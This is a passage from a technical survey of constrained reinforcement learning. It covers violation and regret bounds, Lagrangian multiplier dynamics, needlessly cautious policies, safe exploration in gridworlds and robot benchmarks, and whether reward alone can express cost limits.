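apart from logarithmic factors and a fixed term. S is the number of states and N is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. Because of the square root, the bound on the average violation per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

This guarantee takes a lot of computation. In every episode, the agent has to solve a new linear program. OptCMDP's program has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step, or 625 variables for a task with five states, five actions and five steps. A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, needs only 125 because it includes the uncertainty about transitions in the estimated costs and rewards, but its fixed term is much larger.

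Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that use multipliers and need less computation. OptDual-CMDP computes a best response to the current λ in each episode, and OptPrimalDual-CMDP takes one small policy step. Both bounds again grow as √K, but they cover only the signed regret and the signed violation. Efroni and colleagues thought this weakness came from the methods rather than the proofs, and they left open whether any Lagrangian method could do better. The 30/70 cycle supports their view. Its positive-part violation grows by 0.21 per round forever, so no proof could give a √K bound on that violation for an agent that computes exact best responses.

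Two later papers present Lagrangian methods that do better by damping the oscillation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* proves that its augmented Lagrangian method, OptAug-CMDP, keeps the positive-part violation on the order of √K. But the designer must supply a policy with slack and know at least a lower bound on that slack. Before exploring, the agent repeats this policy until its estimates are accurate enough for the proof to hold. The number of repetitions grows with 1/slack² when the slack is small. For the task with five states, five actions, five steps and a slack of 1, the formula gives tens of thousands of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

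*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, which shares four authors with that paper, does not need the known policy. Its regularised primal-dual method was the first efficient primal-dual method with a positive-part violation proved to grow more slowly than K. The proved rate is K^(13/14), so the bound on the average violation shrinks only as K^(−1/14), and halving it takes 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times as many episodes. The paper describes the method as needing no prior knowledge, but the theorem's step size depends on how much slack the task allows.

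Even a weak positive-part bound limits how often serious violations occur. If the positive-part violation totals 50 over 10,000 episodes, at most 500 episodes exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. A signed violation of 50, or even 0, does not bound that number.

The regularised method did much better than its bound when Müller and colleagues tested it on a randomly generated task with five states, five actions and five steps. They set the safety reward to 1 minus the main reward, plus a little noise, because independently drawn rewards and safety would rarely conflict. They averaged five independent runs of 4,000 episodes each. The regularised method had the smaller positive-part violation, but the plain method did better on the signed measures. Changing the plain method's step size made the oscillation faster or slower but no smaller.

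The reported results for each method come from the best of six combinations of settings, chosen in hindsight. The settings from the theorem were too cautious to show any benefit without many more episodes.

### Exploring without violations

Müller and colleagues point out that no agent can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it has some prior knowledge, since it can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that one known safe policy is enough. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with this policy and its expected cost. In each episode, it plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate, the highest cost the data allow, is within the limit.

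The known policy's slack makes this possible. Suppose the agent in the two-action task knows that the safe action has zero cost and that no action has a cost above 3. It can try the risky action with probability 0.1 straight away, because the expected cost would be 0.3 in the worst case. With the same margin of error as before, it can raise p to 0.25 after 50 tries and to 0.294 after 5,000. No policy along the way exceeds the limit.

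Over 10,000 rounds, this agent takes the risky action about 2,850 times, although the limit allows 3,000. It therefore gives up about 150 units of reward, while the optimistic agent overshot the limit by 156. In this task, a cautious agent's ignorance leads to lost reward instead of violations, in a similar amount.

In longer tasks, the proved loss is larger. With high probability, OptPess-LP has zero violation and a regret of at most the order of

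(H³/(d − c₀)) × √(S³ A K)

plus a fixed term, where A is the number of actions and c₀ is the known policy's cost. With five states, five actions, five steps and a slack of 1, this is 25 times the bound for OptCMDP. Halving the slack doubles it. Both are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

The method cannot work without slack, because if the limit in the two-action task were 0, the agent could never try an action that might have a cost, even if the action was harmless. "Zero violation" refers to expected cost, so a single run can still go over the limit.

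The designer also has to find a safe policy first. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds* describes this requirement as realistic in many settings and gives the example of a race car that stays well inside the track but may be arbitrarily slow. DOPE, a later zero-violation method by Bura and colleagues (2022), also assumes that a safe policy is known in advance.

In an older approach called conservative exploration, the agent follows a known baseline policy to build up credit, then takes riskier actions. It deliberately relies on cancellation, using the earlier credit to offset any later shortfall. Efroni and colleagues judge that such methods perform poorly in practice because they are too conservative.

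| Method | Violation covered by the guarantee | Growth over K episodes | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | positive-part | √K | only that a feasible policy exists |
| OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP | signed | √K | a bound on the optimal multiplier |
| OptAug-CMDP | positive-part | √K | a policy with slack, and how much |
| Regularised primal-dual | positive-part | K^(13/14) | how much slack is possible |
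| OptPess-LP | positive-part | none | a policy with slack, and its cost |

### Violations in gridworlds

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested another method that starts from a safe policy. Their robot crosses a 25-by-25 grid in which about 30% of the squares are obstacles. Each time it drives over an obstacle, it adds 1 to the cost, which was limited to either 1 or 5 per episode. Reaching the destination earns 1,000, each move uses 1 unit of fuel, and 5% of the time the robot moves in a random direction.

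Their method spreads the current policy's slack over the steps of an episode. Suppose the robot takes 40 steps and hits one obstacle on average, and the limit is 5. The slack is then 4, which allows an extra 0.1 per step. In each square, the next policy may differ from the current one if this raises the expected remaining cost by at most about 0.1. The method then measures the new policy's slack and repeats. If the estimates are exact and the first policy is within the limit, every later policy is too.

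In the learning experiments, Chow and colleagues made the task harder by starting the robots with a random policy rather than a safe one, so the guarantee didn't apply at first. Once the Lyapunov agents found a safe policy, their later policies stayed within the limit, even though neural networks made the estimates inexact. The Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and were more likely to break the limit during training. Chow and colleagues plotted the costs as curves averaged over 20 trials but didn't report how many violations occurred.

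In the main comparison, the Lagrangian agents used a fixed penalty weight that Chow and colleagues had chosen by an extensive grid search. Because the weight never changed, the violations must have come from the learning process itself or from the choice of weight, rather than from the multiplier climbing or oscillating. In a separate test, agents that adjusted the multiplier during training did about as badly or worse.

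Chow and colleagues also compared planning methods that knew the transitions and costs exactly, so ignorance of these could not explain any violations. The Lagrangian method found near-optimal policies on most grids but began to break the limit as the obstacles became denser, which they attribute to numerical problems. On a 60 by 60 grid, the linear program found the exact optimum but took more than 9,500 seconds. Their own policy-iteration method took about 1,500 seconds (60 rounds of about 25 seconds each) but did not guarantee an optimal result.

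The Lyapunov method doesn't always keep to the limit either. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) compared it with a new method on a similar grid, where each pit the agent crosses adds a cost of 10. Over 20 random seeds, the new method kept to the limit better but earned somewhat less reward. Both agents explored by occasionally making random moves, which can take an agent into a pit even when its policy would avoid it.

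The island navigation task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small tasks for testing the safety of learning agents, is a stricter test. A robot has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, which would break it and end the episode. The robot can always read its distance to the nearest water, and the designers want this distance to stay above zero even during learning. As a CMDP, the task would have a cost of 1 for entering the water and a limit of 0 in every episode.

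The distance reading makes safe exploration possible in principle. One move changes the distance by at most 1, so any move is safe when the robot is at least two squares from the water. The robot could stay that far away until it learned what its actions do. But the two standard deep-learning agents the designers tested, Rainbow and A2C, had no way to use the reading. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times during a million steps of training.

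That count shows how many violations an agent can commit when it learns by trial and error without a constraint. Neither agent had a multiplier, so the count can't show how one would perform. Many of Rainbow's falls probably came from deliberate exploration, since it began by choosing every move at random and reduced the share of random moves to 1% over 900,000 steps. The designers also left out the worst-performing quarter of the runs, so a typical set of runs might look worse.

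*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses the same task with a heavy penalty for entering the water. It notes that the island never changes and the goal is close to the start, so an agent can memorise a safe sequence of moves. A low count of falls therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to recognise danger.

### When violations during training matter

Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so if the designer will deploy only the final policy, the number of violations during training matters little. In that case, the positive-part violation is useful mainly as a sign that the policy is still oscillating.

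On a real system, the right measure of violation depends on the kind of cost. In Altman's queue, the limit applies to average delay, so a fast hour makes up for a slow one and the signed violation is a reasonable measure. A robot that falls in the water and breaks can't make up for it later, so the number of falls matters from the first episode, and a guarantee that the average violation will eventually vanish is little help.

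Designers often combine the two by training the agent in a simulator and then letting it continue to learn on the real system. Simulator training can remove the climb, because λ starts near its final value, and can supply the safe policy that OptPess-LP needs. The oscillation continues after the move unless the update rule damps it. The agent is also still ignorant of the real system wherever the simulator is wrong. If the risky action costs 1 in the simulator but 1.5 in reality, a policy with p = 0.3 has a real cost of 0.45 and breaks the limit from the first day. A policy with p = 0.15 would cost 0.225 and stay within it. A safe policy from a simulator therefore needs enough slack to cover the simulator's errors as well as the agent's exploration.

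## Overly cautious final policies and the settings that cause them

Some slack, or unused limit, is useful as a safety margin, but a final policy is needlessly cautious if another policy within the limit would have earned more reward. In the two-action task, each 0.1 of slack lowers the reward by 0.1, and the always-safe policy earns nothing. In larger tasks the best possible reward is usually unknown, so people tend to judge caution by slack, which can be misleading.

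*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) compared nine methods on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. On Ant Run, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of only 2.4 and a reward of 983. The best agent within the limit earned 992, so leaving nine-tenths of the limit unused lost very little reward. On Humanoid Run, all nine methods had a cost of 0, yet PPO-Lagrangian earned 1,496 and the best method earned 4,632.

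*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a suite of robot tasks modelled on Safety Gym, reports a clearer case of needless caution. On DoggoGoal1, where a four-legged robot walks to a target among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 0. Constrained policy optimization reached a reward of 12.7 at a cost of 12.4, about half the limit of 25. On the harder DoggoGoal2, four methods with multipliers all ended with a reward below 0.1 and a cost of 0. But no other method within the limit got a reward above 0.3, so the low rewards may be due to the difficulty of the task.

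### How the multiplier stays too high

At a cost limit of d, a risky round in the two-action task raises λ by η(1 − d) and a safe round lowers it by ηd. An increase built up over n risky rounds therefore takes

n(1 − d)/d

safe rounds to drain away. This is 2.3n rounds at d = 0.3 and 19n at d = 0.05, whatever the step size. The natural policy gradient run described earlier fits this rule. Its multiplier went on rising for 25 iterations after passing 1, then took 59 to come back down. At a limit of 0.05, 25 fully risky rounds would need 475 safe ones.

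The slow descent keeps the average cost at the limit, since one risky round and 19 safe ones average 0.05. It also reduces total reward by a similar amount at either limit (0.7n or 0.95n), because the optimal policy earns less per round when the limit is strict. But a run with the strict limit is much more likely to stop during a cautious phase, which matters to a designer who keeps only the final policy.

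A high starting value of λ has the same effect, even without any risky rounds. If λ starts at 5 and η = 0.01, each safe round lowers λ by 0.003, so the agent plays safe for about 1,333 rounds and gives up 400 units of reward. If training ends after 1,000 rounds, λ is still 2 and the final policy earns nothing. With a limit of 0.05, the agent plays safe for 8,000 rounds.

An agent that learns gradually takes even longer to recover, because its policy also has to change back after λ falls. With the step sizes from Lu and colleagues' run, λ falls from 5 to 1 in about 211 iterations. By then the log-odds of the risky action have dropped to about −585. They start to rise only once λ is below 1, and the agent needs roughly another 450 iterations to return to p = 0.3. λ is zero for most of that time, so the agent keeps avoiding the risky action after the penalty is gone.

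The agent can also drive λ up itself if it doesn't yet know how to lower its cost. A robot that cannot steer will hit obstacles however high the penalty is. If an agent in the two-action task were stuck on the risky action for 1,000 rounds, λ would reach 7, and the agent would then choose the safe action for 2,000 rounds before λ fell back to 1.

A single multiplier causes another kind of caution when the safety requirement applies to each state separately. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the multiplier-network method ALaM, point out that adding up the violations from all states and weighting the total by one multiplier penalises safe and dangerous states alike. The policy can then be too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

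### Choosing a policy from an oscillating run

If the best-response agent's run stops at a random point, the final policy has a 70% chance of being the always-safe one, which earns nothing. At a limit of 0.05, the chance is 95%.

Testing the policy before deployment can make this worse. Suppose the designer saves every policy and deploys the latest one that meets the limit. The only policies in this run are "always risky" and "always safe", so the designer always deploys "always safe", which earns nothing.

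A gradual learner passes through intermediate policies, so the designer could pick the saved policy with the highest reward within the limit. This requires accurate cost estimates, because the policy crosses p = 0.3 quickly. With only ten test runs per policy, the designer could easily mistake p = 0.45 for p = 0.3.

### The price of a safety margin

Designers sometimes train against a stricter limit than the real one to allow for errors. A small margin lowers reward by about its size times the shadow price λ*. In the two-action task λ* is 1, so training with a limit of 0.25 instead of 0.3 lowers reward by 0.05.

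The margin has to be large if the designer can run only a few tests. For a policy to have a 95% chance of averaging no more than 0.3 over ten test runs, or at most three risky outcomes, p can be no higher than about 0.15, half the optimal value. With 100 test runs, p can be about 0.23. A stricter training limit also makes the multiplier fall more slowly. At a limit of 0.15, it takes 5.7 safe rounds to cancel the increase from one risky round.

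Dey and colleagues' method, P2BPO, builds a margin into the penalty. They illustrate it with a small gridworld in which five paths to a treasure have costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the limit is 2. An ordinary penalty would apply only to the paths with costs of 3 and 4. P2BPO also applies a small penalty to the path with a cost of exactly 2, to discourage the agent from moving back and forth across the limit. A parameter, which they choose by binary search, controls how far the penalty extends into the safe region, so the margin also needs tuning.

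### Penalties that arrive before the reward

An early penalty can also stop the agent from ever finding the reward. Suppose the risky action has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 10, instead of giving 1 every time. With λ = 0.5, its average value is still 0.5 higher than the safe action's. But most tries bring only the penalty, and an agent that gives up after five tries without a reward will abandon the action 59% of the time. With λ = 0, those five tries would score the same as the safe action, so they would not count against the risky action.

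Once the agent stops taking risks, λ falls towards zero, which should lead the agent to try the risky action again. This works if the agent estimates reward and cost separately, as Stooke and colleagues do because λ may change quickly. An agent that stores only the penalised reward keeps its old estimate of −0.5 for the risky action, and never corrects it because it no longer tries the action.

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this problem in Goal Cycle, a small gridworld in which exploring can incur a penalty. When the penalty was large, agents failed to learn effective strategies. The researchers produced an expert by training an agent for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 and then raising it to 1.0. The larger penalty therefore still allowed a good policy but made it harder to find. The penalty was a fixed part of the reward, not a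 Lagrange multiplier, so the experiment only suggests what a high starting multiplier could do.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested constrained agents in GuardedMaze, a gridworld with a short path to the goal, where a guard may appear, and a longer one. An agent that considered only average cost took the short path. A risk-averse agent, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, took neither path when the guard was unlikely to appear. The paper's explanation is that this agent overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored too little. An agent that explored more optimistically found the correct path. The excessive caution came from the treatment of risk, and the experiment doesn't show whether a high multiplier alone would have had the same effect.

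Robots can fail in the same way. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a four-legged robot could learn to stand still because doing so avoided several of the penalties. The researchers multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1, so the robot first learned to walk and then learned to walk well. *RLVP* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents were trained with a penalty and no reward for completing the task. Their success fell to zero for every random seed, while agents trained without the penalty continued to improve.

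A multiplier that starts at 0 provides this kind of schedule automatically, but the agent breaks the limit while the multiplier first climbs. In a simulator, this is usually worth it. On a real system, the designer may have to accept slower learning or begin with a policy that already earns some reward safely.

### Choosing the settings

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
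| Starting λ | The agent breaks the limit until λ has climbed | The agent plays safe until λ has drained, and may miss the reward |
| Step size | Every climb and descent takes longer | λ jumps between extremes and the agent learns little about reward |
| Cap on λ | The penalty never becomes strong enough to enforce the limit | The cap does nothing to shorten the descent |
| Reward scale, with other settings unchanged | The penalty is too strong for the rewards | The penalty is too weak for the rewards |
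| Cost limit used in training | The policy gives up reward, and λ drains slowly | The policy is unsafe |

The multiplier's starting value matters most when training is short or the agent has already learned a policy. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) let agents trained on recorded data continue learning by trial and error. On the BallCircle task, a well-chosen starting multiplier kept costs under control, while a poor one led to significant violations and slower learning. According to the paper, too large a value stops the agent from exploring actions with high rewards.

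Stooke and colleagues tested a wide range of step sizes on DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50. Increasing the step size made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return fell at the largest values. On DoggoButton1, a step size of 0.1 made λ swing between extremes, and the agent's return was lower than with 0.001.

Some agents divide the penalised reward by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge policy updates. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which is 17% at λ = 5 and 1% at λ = 100, so the agent learns almost nothing about how to earn reward while λ is high. In one set of experiments, adding a proportional term to the multiplier update kept λ steadier and the return higher.

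*Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high multiplier step size causes excessive oscillation. This seems to contradict this result, but the two are compatible if the oscillation is in the multiplier, because Stooke and colleagues' fast updates smoothed the cost by changing λ sharply. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that the results of Lagrangian methods depended heavily on the step size.

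A designer can't safely copy a step size from another task. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* used 0.00001 with a cost limit of 0.1, while *Safety-Gymnasium* used 0.035 with a limit of 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so 0.035 is roughly the largest change in λ per update rather than a number to multiply by the excess cost.

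A cap on λ limits how long the agent can remain cautious after an overshoot. In the two-action task with η = 0.01 and a cap of 2, λ takes at most 333 safe rounds to return to 1. With a cap of 100, it could take 33,000. With any cap below 1, the risky action always gives the higher penalized return, so the agent never obeys the limit. A designer who has a policy with known slack can choose a high enough cap using the earlier bound on λ*, which is the possible gain in return divided by that slack.

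The right values for all of these depend on the scale of the rewards. If λ starts at 1 with η = 0.01 in the two-action task, making every reward ten times smaller lowers λ* to 0.1, and the agent plays safe for the first 300 rounds. Making every reward ten times larger raises λ* to 10, and the agent takes the risky action for the first 1,286 rounds.

Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1, a simple navigation task, by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three agents learned very differently. After the researchers rescaled the cost gradient to match the reward gradient, the learning curves became nearly identical. They suggest 1 as the natural starting value with this rescaling, although their own runs started at 0.

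### The Mars rover and the first fixed-weight comparisons

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested an adjusted multiplier on a small gridworld. A rover must travel from the top left corner to a goal in the top right. Shorter routes pass more rocks, and hitting a rock ends the episode. The rover moves at random 5% of the time, so any path next to a rock carries some risk of a crash. Tessler and colleagues tried limits of 0.5 and 0.01 on the probability of a crash.

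The starting value of λ matters in this task because each step earns −0.01 and reaching the goal earns 0. With no penalty, crashing into the nearest rock can be better than walking to the goal, since it ends the episode sooner. With Tessler and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever scores −1, so once λ is above 1, wandering forever is better than crashing. They started λ at 0.6, which makes a crash as bad as about 91 steps of walking, and said that this shortened the early part of training.

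The step size was 0.000025, with one update to the multiplier λ at the end of each episode. With a limit of 0.01, an episode without a crash lowers λ by 0.00000025. If the starting value had been 0.1 too high, the agent would have needed 400,000 episodes without a crash to correct it. A crash raises λ by 99 times as much, so a starting value that was too low would have been much easier to correct.

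Tessler and colleagues' method learned faster and more steadily than a standard Lagrangian method at both limits, and the rover took safer routes under the stricter limit. But the experiment doesn't show whether early penalties can keep the rover from finding the reward, because the researchers sometimes started it on a random square early in training to avoid exploration problems. This made the goal easier to find.

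They compared the adjusted multiplier with fixed weights only on six simulated robots. The robots had to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25%, to prolong the life of the motors. Each entry below gives torque and reward for three of them:

| Penalty weight | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4%, 94 | 37.8%, 2,990 | 24.6%, 3,364 |
| 0.00001 | 37.4%, 65 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 28.4%, 3,199 |
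| 0.1 | 32.8%, 17 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.6%, 824 |
| 100 | 2.4%, 12 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 17.8%, 266 |
| Adjusted during training | 24.0%, 73 | 26.7%, 1,547 | 25.2%, 592 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 was too weak for Swimmer and so strong for HalfCheetah that the robot earned no reward. The adjusted multiplier earned much more on HalfCheetah, though it ended slightly over the limit. On Walker2d, however, the agent with no penalty was within the limit and earned more than five times as much as the one with the adjusted multiplier.

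Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large fixed penalty makes the agent concentrate on the constraint early in training and ignore the reward. This may have happened in HalfCheetah, but 0.1 may also have been too large throughout training. Raising the weight gradually to 0.1, as in Goal Cycle, would have distinguished the two explanations. The comparison also included no weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, and one of those might have matched the adjusted multiplier.

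### Trade-off curves on eight robot tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) later tested a much finer range of weights in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. In four of the tasks a simple robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a legged robot runs under a speed limit. They then compared three methods at two cost limits per task: a fixed weight chosen for that limit from the first test's results, the usual gradient update, and a PID update. The March 2026 version of the paper covers 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, with ten random seeds per setting.

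Plotting return against cost for the fixed weights gives a trade-off curve, also called a Pareto frontier. Where the curve is steep, tightening the limit greatly reduces return. On PointCircle, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. On PointButton, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again.

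Hopper's measured curve can't be the true frontier, because the true frontier is concave, as explained earlier, so its slope never increases. The measured curve therefore reflects what the learning algorithm found, along with noise and smoothing. In a preliminary test on PointCircle, another algorithm, soft actor-critic, produced a generally worse curve.

The table gives the average return and cost over the last 5% of training for some of the comparisons:

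| Task and cost limit | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle, 10 | 43.4 at cost 3.9 | 42.4 at cost 9.6 | 41.3 at cost 4.1 |
| PointCircle, 25 | 45.2 at cost 4.8 | 41.8 at cost 19.9 | 46.1 at cost 23.4 |
| PointGoal, 10 | 5.8 at cost 8.5 | 6.6 at cost 9.1 | 22.3 at cost 27.5 |
| PointGoal, 25 | 23.8 at cost 25.5 | 22.8 at cost 25.5 | 24.7 at cost 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 at cost 6.3 | 1,683 at cost 24.5 | 1,444 at cost 26.6 |
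| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 at cost 284 | 2,940 at cost 315 | 3,366 at cost 387 |

In each of the 16 comparisons, the winner was the method with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit. The gradient update won seven, PID won six, and the fixed weight won two. The remaining comparison, PointGoal with a limit of 25, had no winner because all three methods exceeded the limit.

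The fixed weights often missed their targets. On PointCircle with a limit of 25, the chosen weight gave a cost of 4.75, though its return was less than one unit below PID's. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, the fixed weights gave costs between 0.5 and 6.3. This caution sometimes reduced return considerably, as on Hopper, where the gradient update earned 30% more. On PointButton, the fixed weight gave a cost of 14.1 at a limit of 25, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing in their estimate of the trade-off curve.

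Another possible reason, suggested by the two-action task, is that a small change in a fixed weight can move the policy from one extreme to the other. The HalfCheetah result at a limit of 400 looks like this. The ten runs had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Seven runs near 0 and three near 930, which is roughly the cost of an unconstrained agent in *Safety-Gymnasium*, would give almost exactly these figures. Spoor and colleagues don't report the individual runs, but with a spread this large, the costs must have been very uneven across runs.

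The gradient update kept average costs close to the limit, as it does in the two-action task. In all 12 comparisons with limits of 10 or 25, its average cost was within about 5 of the limit. We can't judge the final policies from these averages, because they cover the last 5% of training, or about 87 batches of experience. An agent alternating between always-risky and always-safe policies would also average close to its limit over that many batches.

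The PID results are weak evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at 0. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, the average cost ended at 27.47, so λ was still rising when training stopped. It had started at 1, and the fixed-weight runs suggested that it needed to reach 4.67. If λ was updated once per batch, a run had 1,750 updates, and the cost would have had to average about 31 for λ to reach that value. The slow rise looks like the initial climb in the two-action task.

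The proportional term was also too small to provide much damping, adding less than 0.002 to λ at an excess cost of 17.5. Stooke and colleagues damped the oscillation with K_P at 0.25 and 1, thousands of times the value here. *Safety-Gymnasium* used a K_P of 0.1 and found that PID agents spent less time far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian agents. Zhang and colleagues say that PID often fails to beat the gradient update in practice, but whether it does probably depends on the gains.

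Spoor and colleagues didn't test the other settings that can make a policy overly cautious. They started every adjusted multiplier at 1 and used one step size for each update rule, so their results can't show how a high starting value or a slow decrease in the multiplier affects the final policy. They also kept the cap on the PID multiplier fixed at 100.

Spoor and colleagues' results show that the return lost to a safety margin depends on the task. With the gradient update, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 made no clear difference to the return on PointCircle, but it cut the return on PointGoal from 22.8 to 6.6. They recommend testing every method at several limits, including one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal.

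Individual runs can break the limit even when the average meets it, so designers may want to train against a stricter limit. On PointCircle, the extra safety would reduce the return only slightly. On PointGoal, it could eliminate most of the return, and a designer might do better to train several agents at the real limit and test each one thoroughly before choosing.

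## Specifying safety as a constraint or as reward

A designer who states safety as a constraint has to choose a starting multiplier, a step size and often a cap, and the policy may still oscillate. A fixed penalty in the reward needs only one number. The extra work makes sense only if a cost limit is easier to set correctly than a penalty, or if it can express something a penalty can't.

### What a cost limit offers

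People outside a project can discuss a limit because it has familiar units. A regulator may well have a view on whether a robot can enter a forbidden area in 1% of its steps, but hardly anyone could say whether it should lose 0.4 or 4 points of reward each time. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) restricts the cost of each step to 1 if a given event occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the fraction of steps with that event, so the designer can choose a limit without first finding out what costs are typical.

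A limit also keeps its meaning when the reward changes. If every reward in the two-action task were ten times larger, the best policy within the limit would still be p = 0.3, but a fixed penalty weight of 1.5 would make the agent always risky instead of always safe. The multiplier's settings still depend on the scale of the reward, but if they are wrong, the designer can see that the agent has missed its limit, whereas a penalty gives no stated target to check against.

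Once the agent is within the limit, it gains nothing by becoming safer. Ray and colleagues count this as an advantage, since they think most safety requirements have a saturation point. But the agent may also take risks for almost no reward. If the risky action earned 0.001 instead of 1, the best policy would still be to take it in three runs out of ten (p = 0.3). A fixed penalty weight of 0.5 would make the agent always choose the safe action. A limit therefore suits harms that stop mattering below some level, such as delay in a queue, better than harms where every instance counts.

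Roy and colleagues tested both approaches on a navigation task designed with video games in mind. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They first searched over fixed penalty weights, trying seven values for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward:

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
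|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All runs met the requirement, and many also did well at the main task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two runs met both requirements and did well at the main task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | No run did both |

They then trained agents with adjusted multipliers, which needed no search over weights. These agents solved the task when given any one of five requirements. When given all five at once, the agent met them all but never learned to reach the goal. It succeeded after the researchers added a sixth requirement, that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

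The comparison isn't quite even, because each penalty run lasted 3 million steps, compared with 10 million for the agents with five requirements. Some of the 343 penalty runs might have succeeded with more training or a finer choice of weights. But the search used about a billion steps in total, roughly 20 times as many as five runs of the constrained agent.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a similar advantage when they trained a vision-language model to drive in a simulator. The benchmark's score for a scene is between 0 and 1, and it drops to 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. They compared several training signals:

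| Training signal | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Weighted reward, equal weights | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Weighted reward, weights adjusted to the starting model's behaviour | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| The benchmark score itself | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constraints with adjusted multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Using the score as the reward worked badly, probably because a single violation removes all information about the rest of the drive. PPO-Lagrangian, with the same constraints, scored 0.737 and 0.536, so the benefit doesn't depend on one algorithm. However, the researchers tried only two sets of weights, and a wider search might have found better ones. The constrained model also missed its 99% targets for avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area, reaching 95.7% and 92.8% on the real test scenes.

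In another experiment, they trained language models on school maths problems, with short answers as the reward and correctness as one of the constraints. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of answers right. A method that combined the same goals without constraints made the answers half as long, but only 76.8% of them were right.

### Whether reward can express every goal

These experiments show that good penalty weights can be hard to find, but such weights may still exist. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If that is right, a cost limit is only a convenience, because some reward would express the same goal.

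Szepesvári wrote *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* partly in reply to this idea. When an optimal policy has to randomise, no fixed penalty weight singles it out, so he concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. But he still finds ordinary reward-based methods useful, as long as the weights keep changing. He recommends updating the multiplier faster than the policy, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

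He tried this on a task with one state, two actions and a threshold of 0.5. At update k, the policy's step size was 1/k and the multiplier's was 1/√k. The policy converged, though slowly and with some oscillation. When he swapped the step sizes, the policy kept jumping between its extremes. He had not seen a complete proof that updating the multiplier faster than the policy works in general.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of goals. In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. This class includes CMDPs and the goal of visiting all state-action pairs as evenly as possible. No deterministic policy is optimal for even visitation, so no fixed reward captures that goal.

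Their solution is a game in which one player sets a new reward each round and the agent learns to maximise it. The average of the agent's occupancy measures approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds. For a CMDP, this amounts to a primal-dual method that returns a mixture policy. The paper's title is therefore true only if the reward can change from round to round.

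Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), note that if the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists. They prefer a stronger test, in which the reward must rank all policies as the designer would. Learning agents rarely find the best policy in a complex task, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

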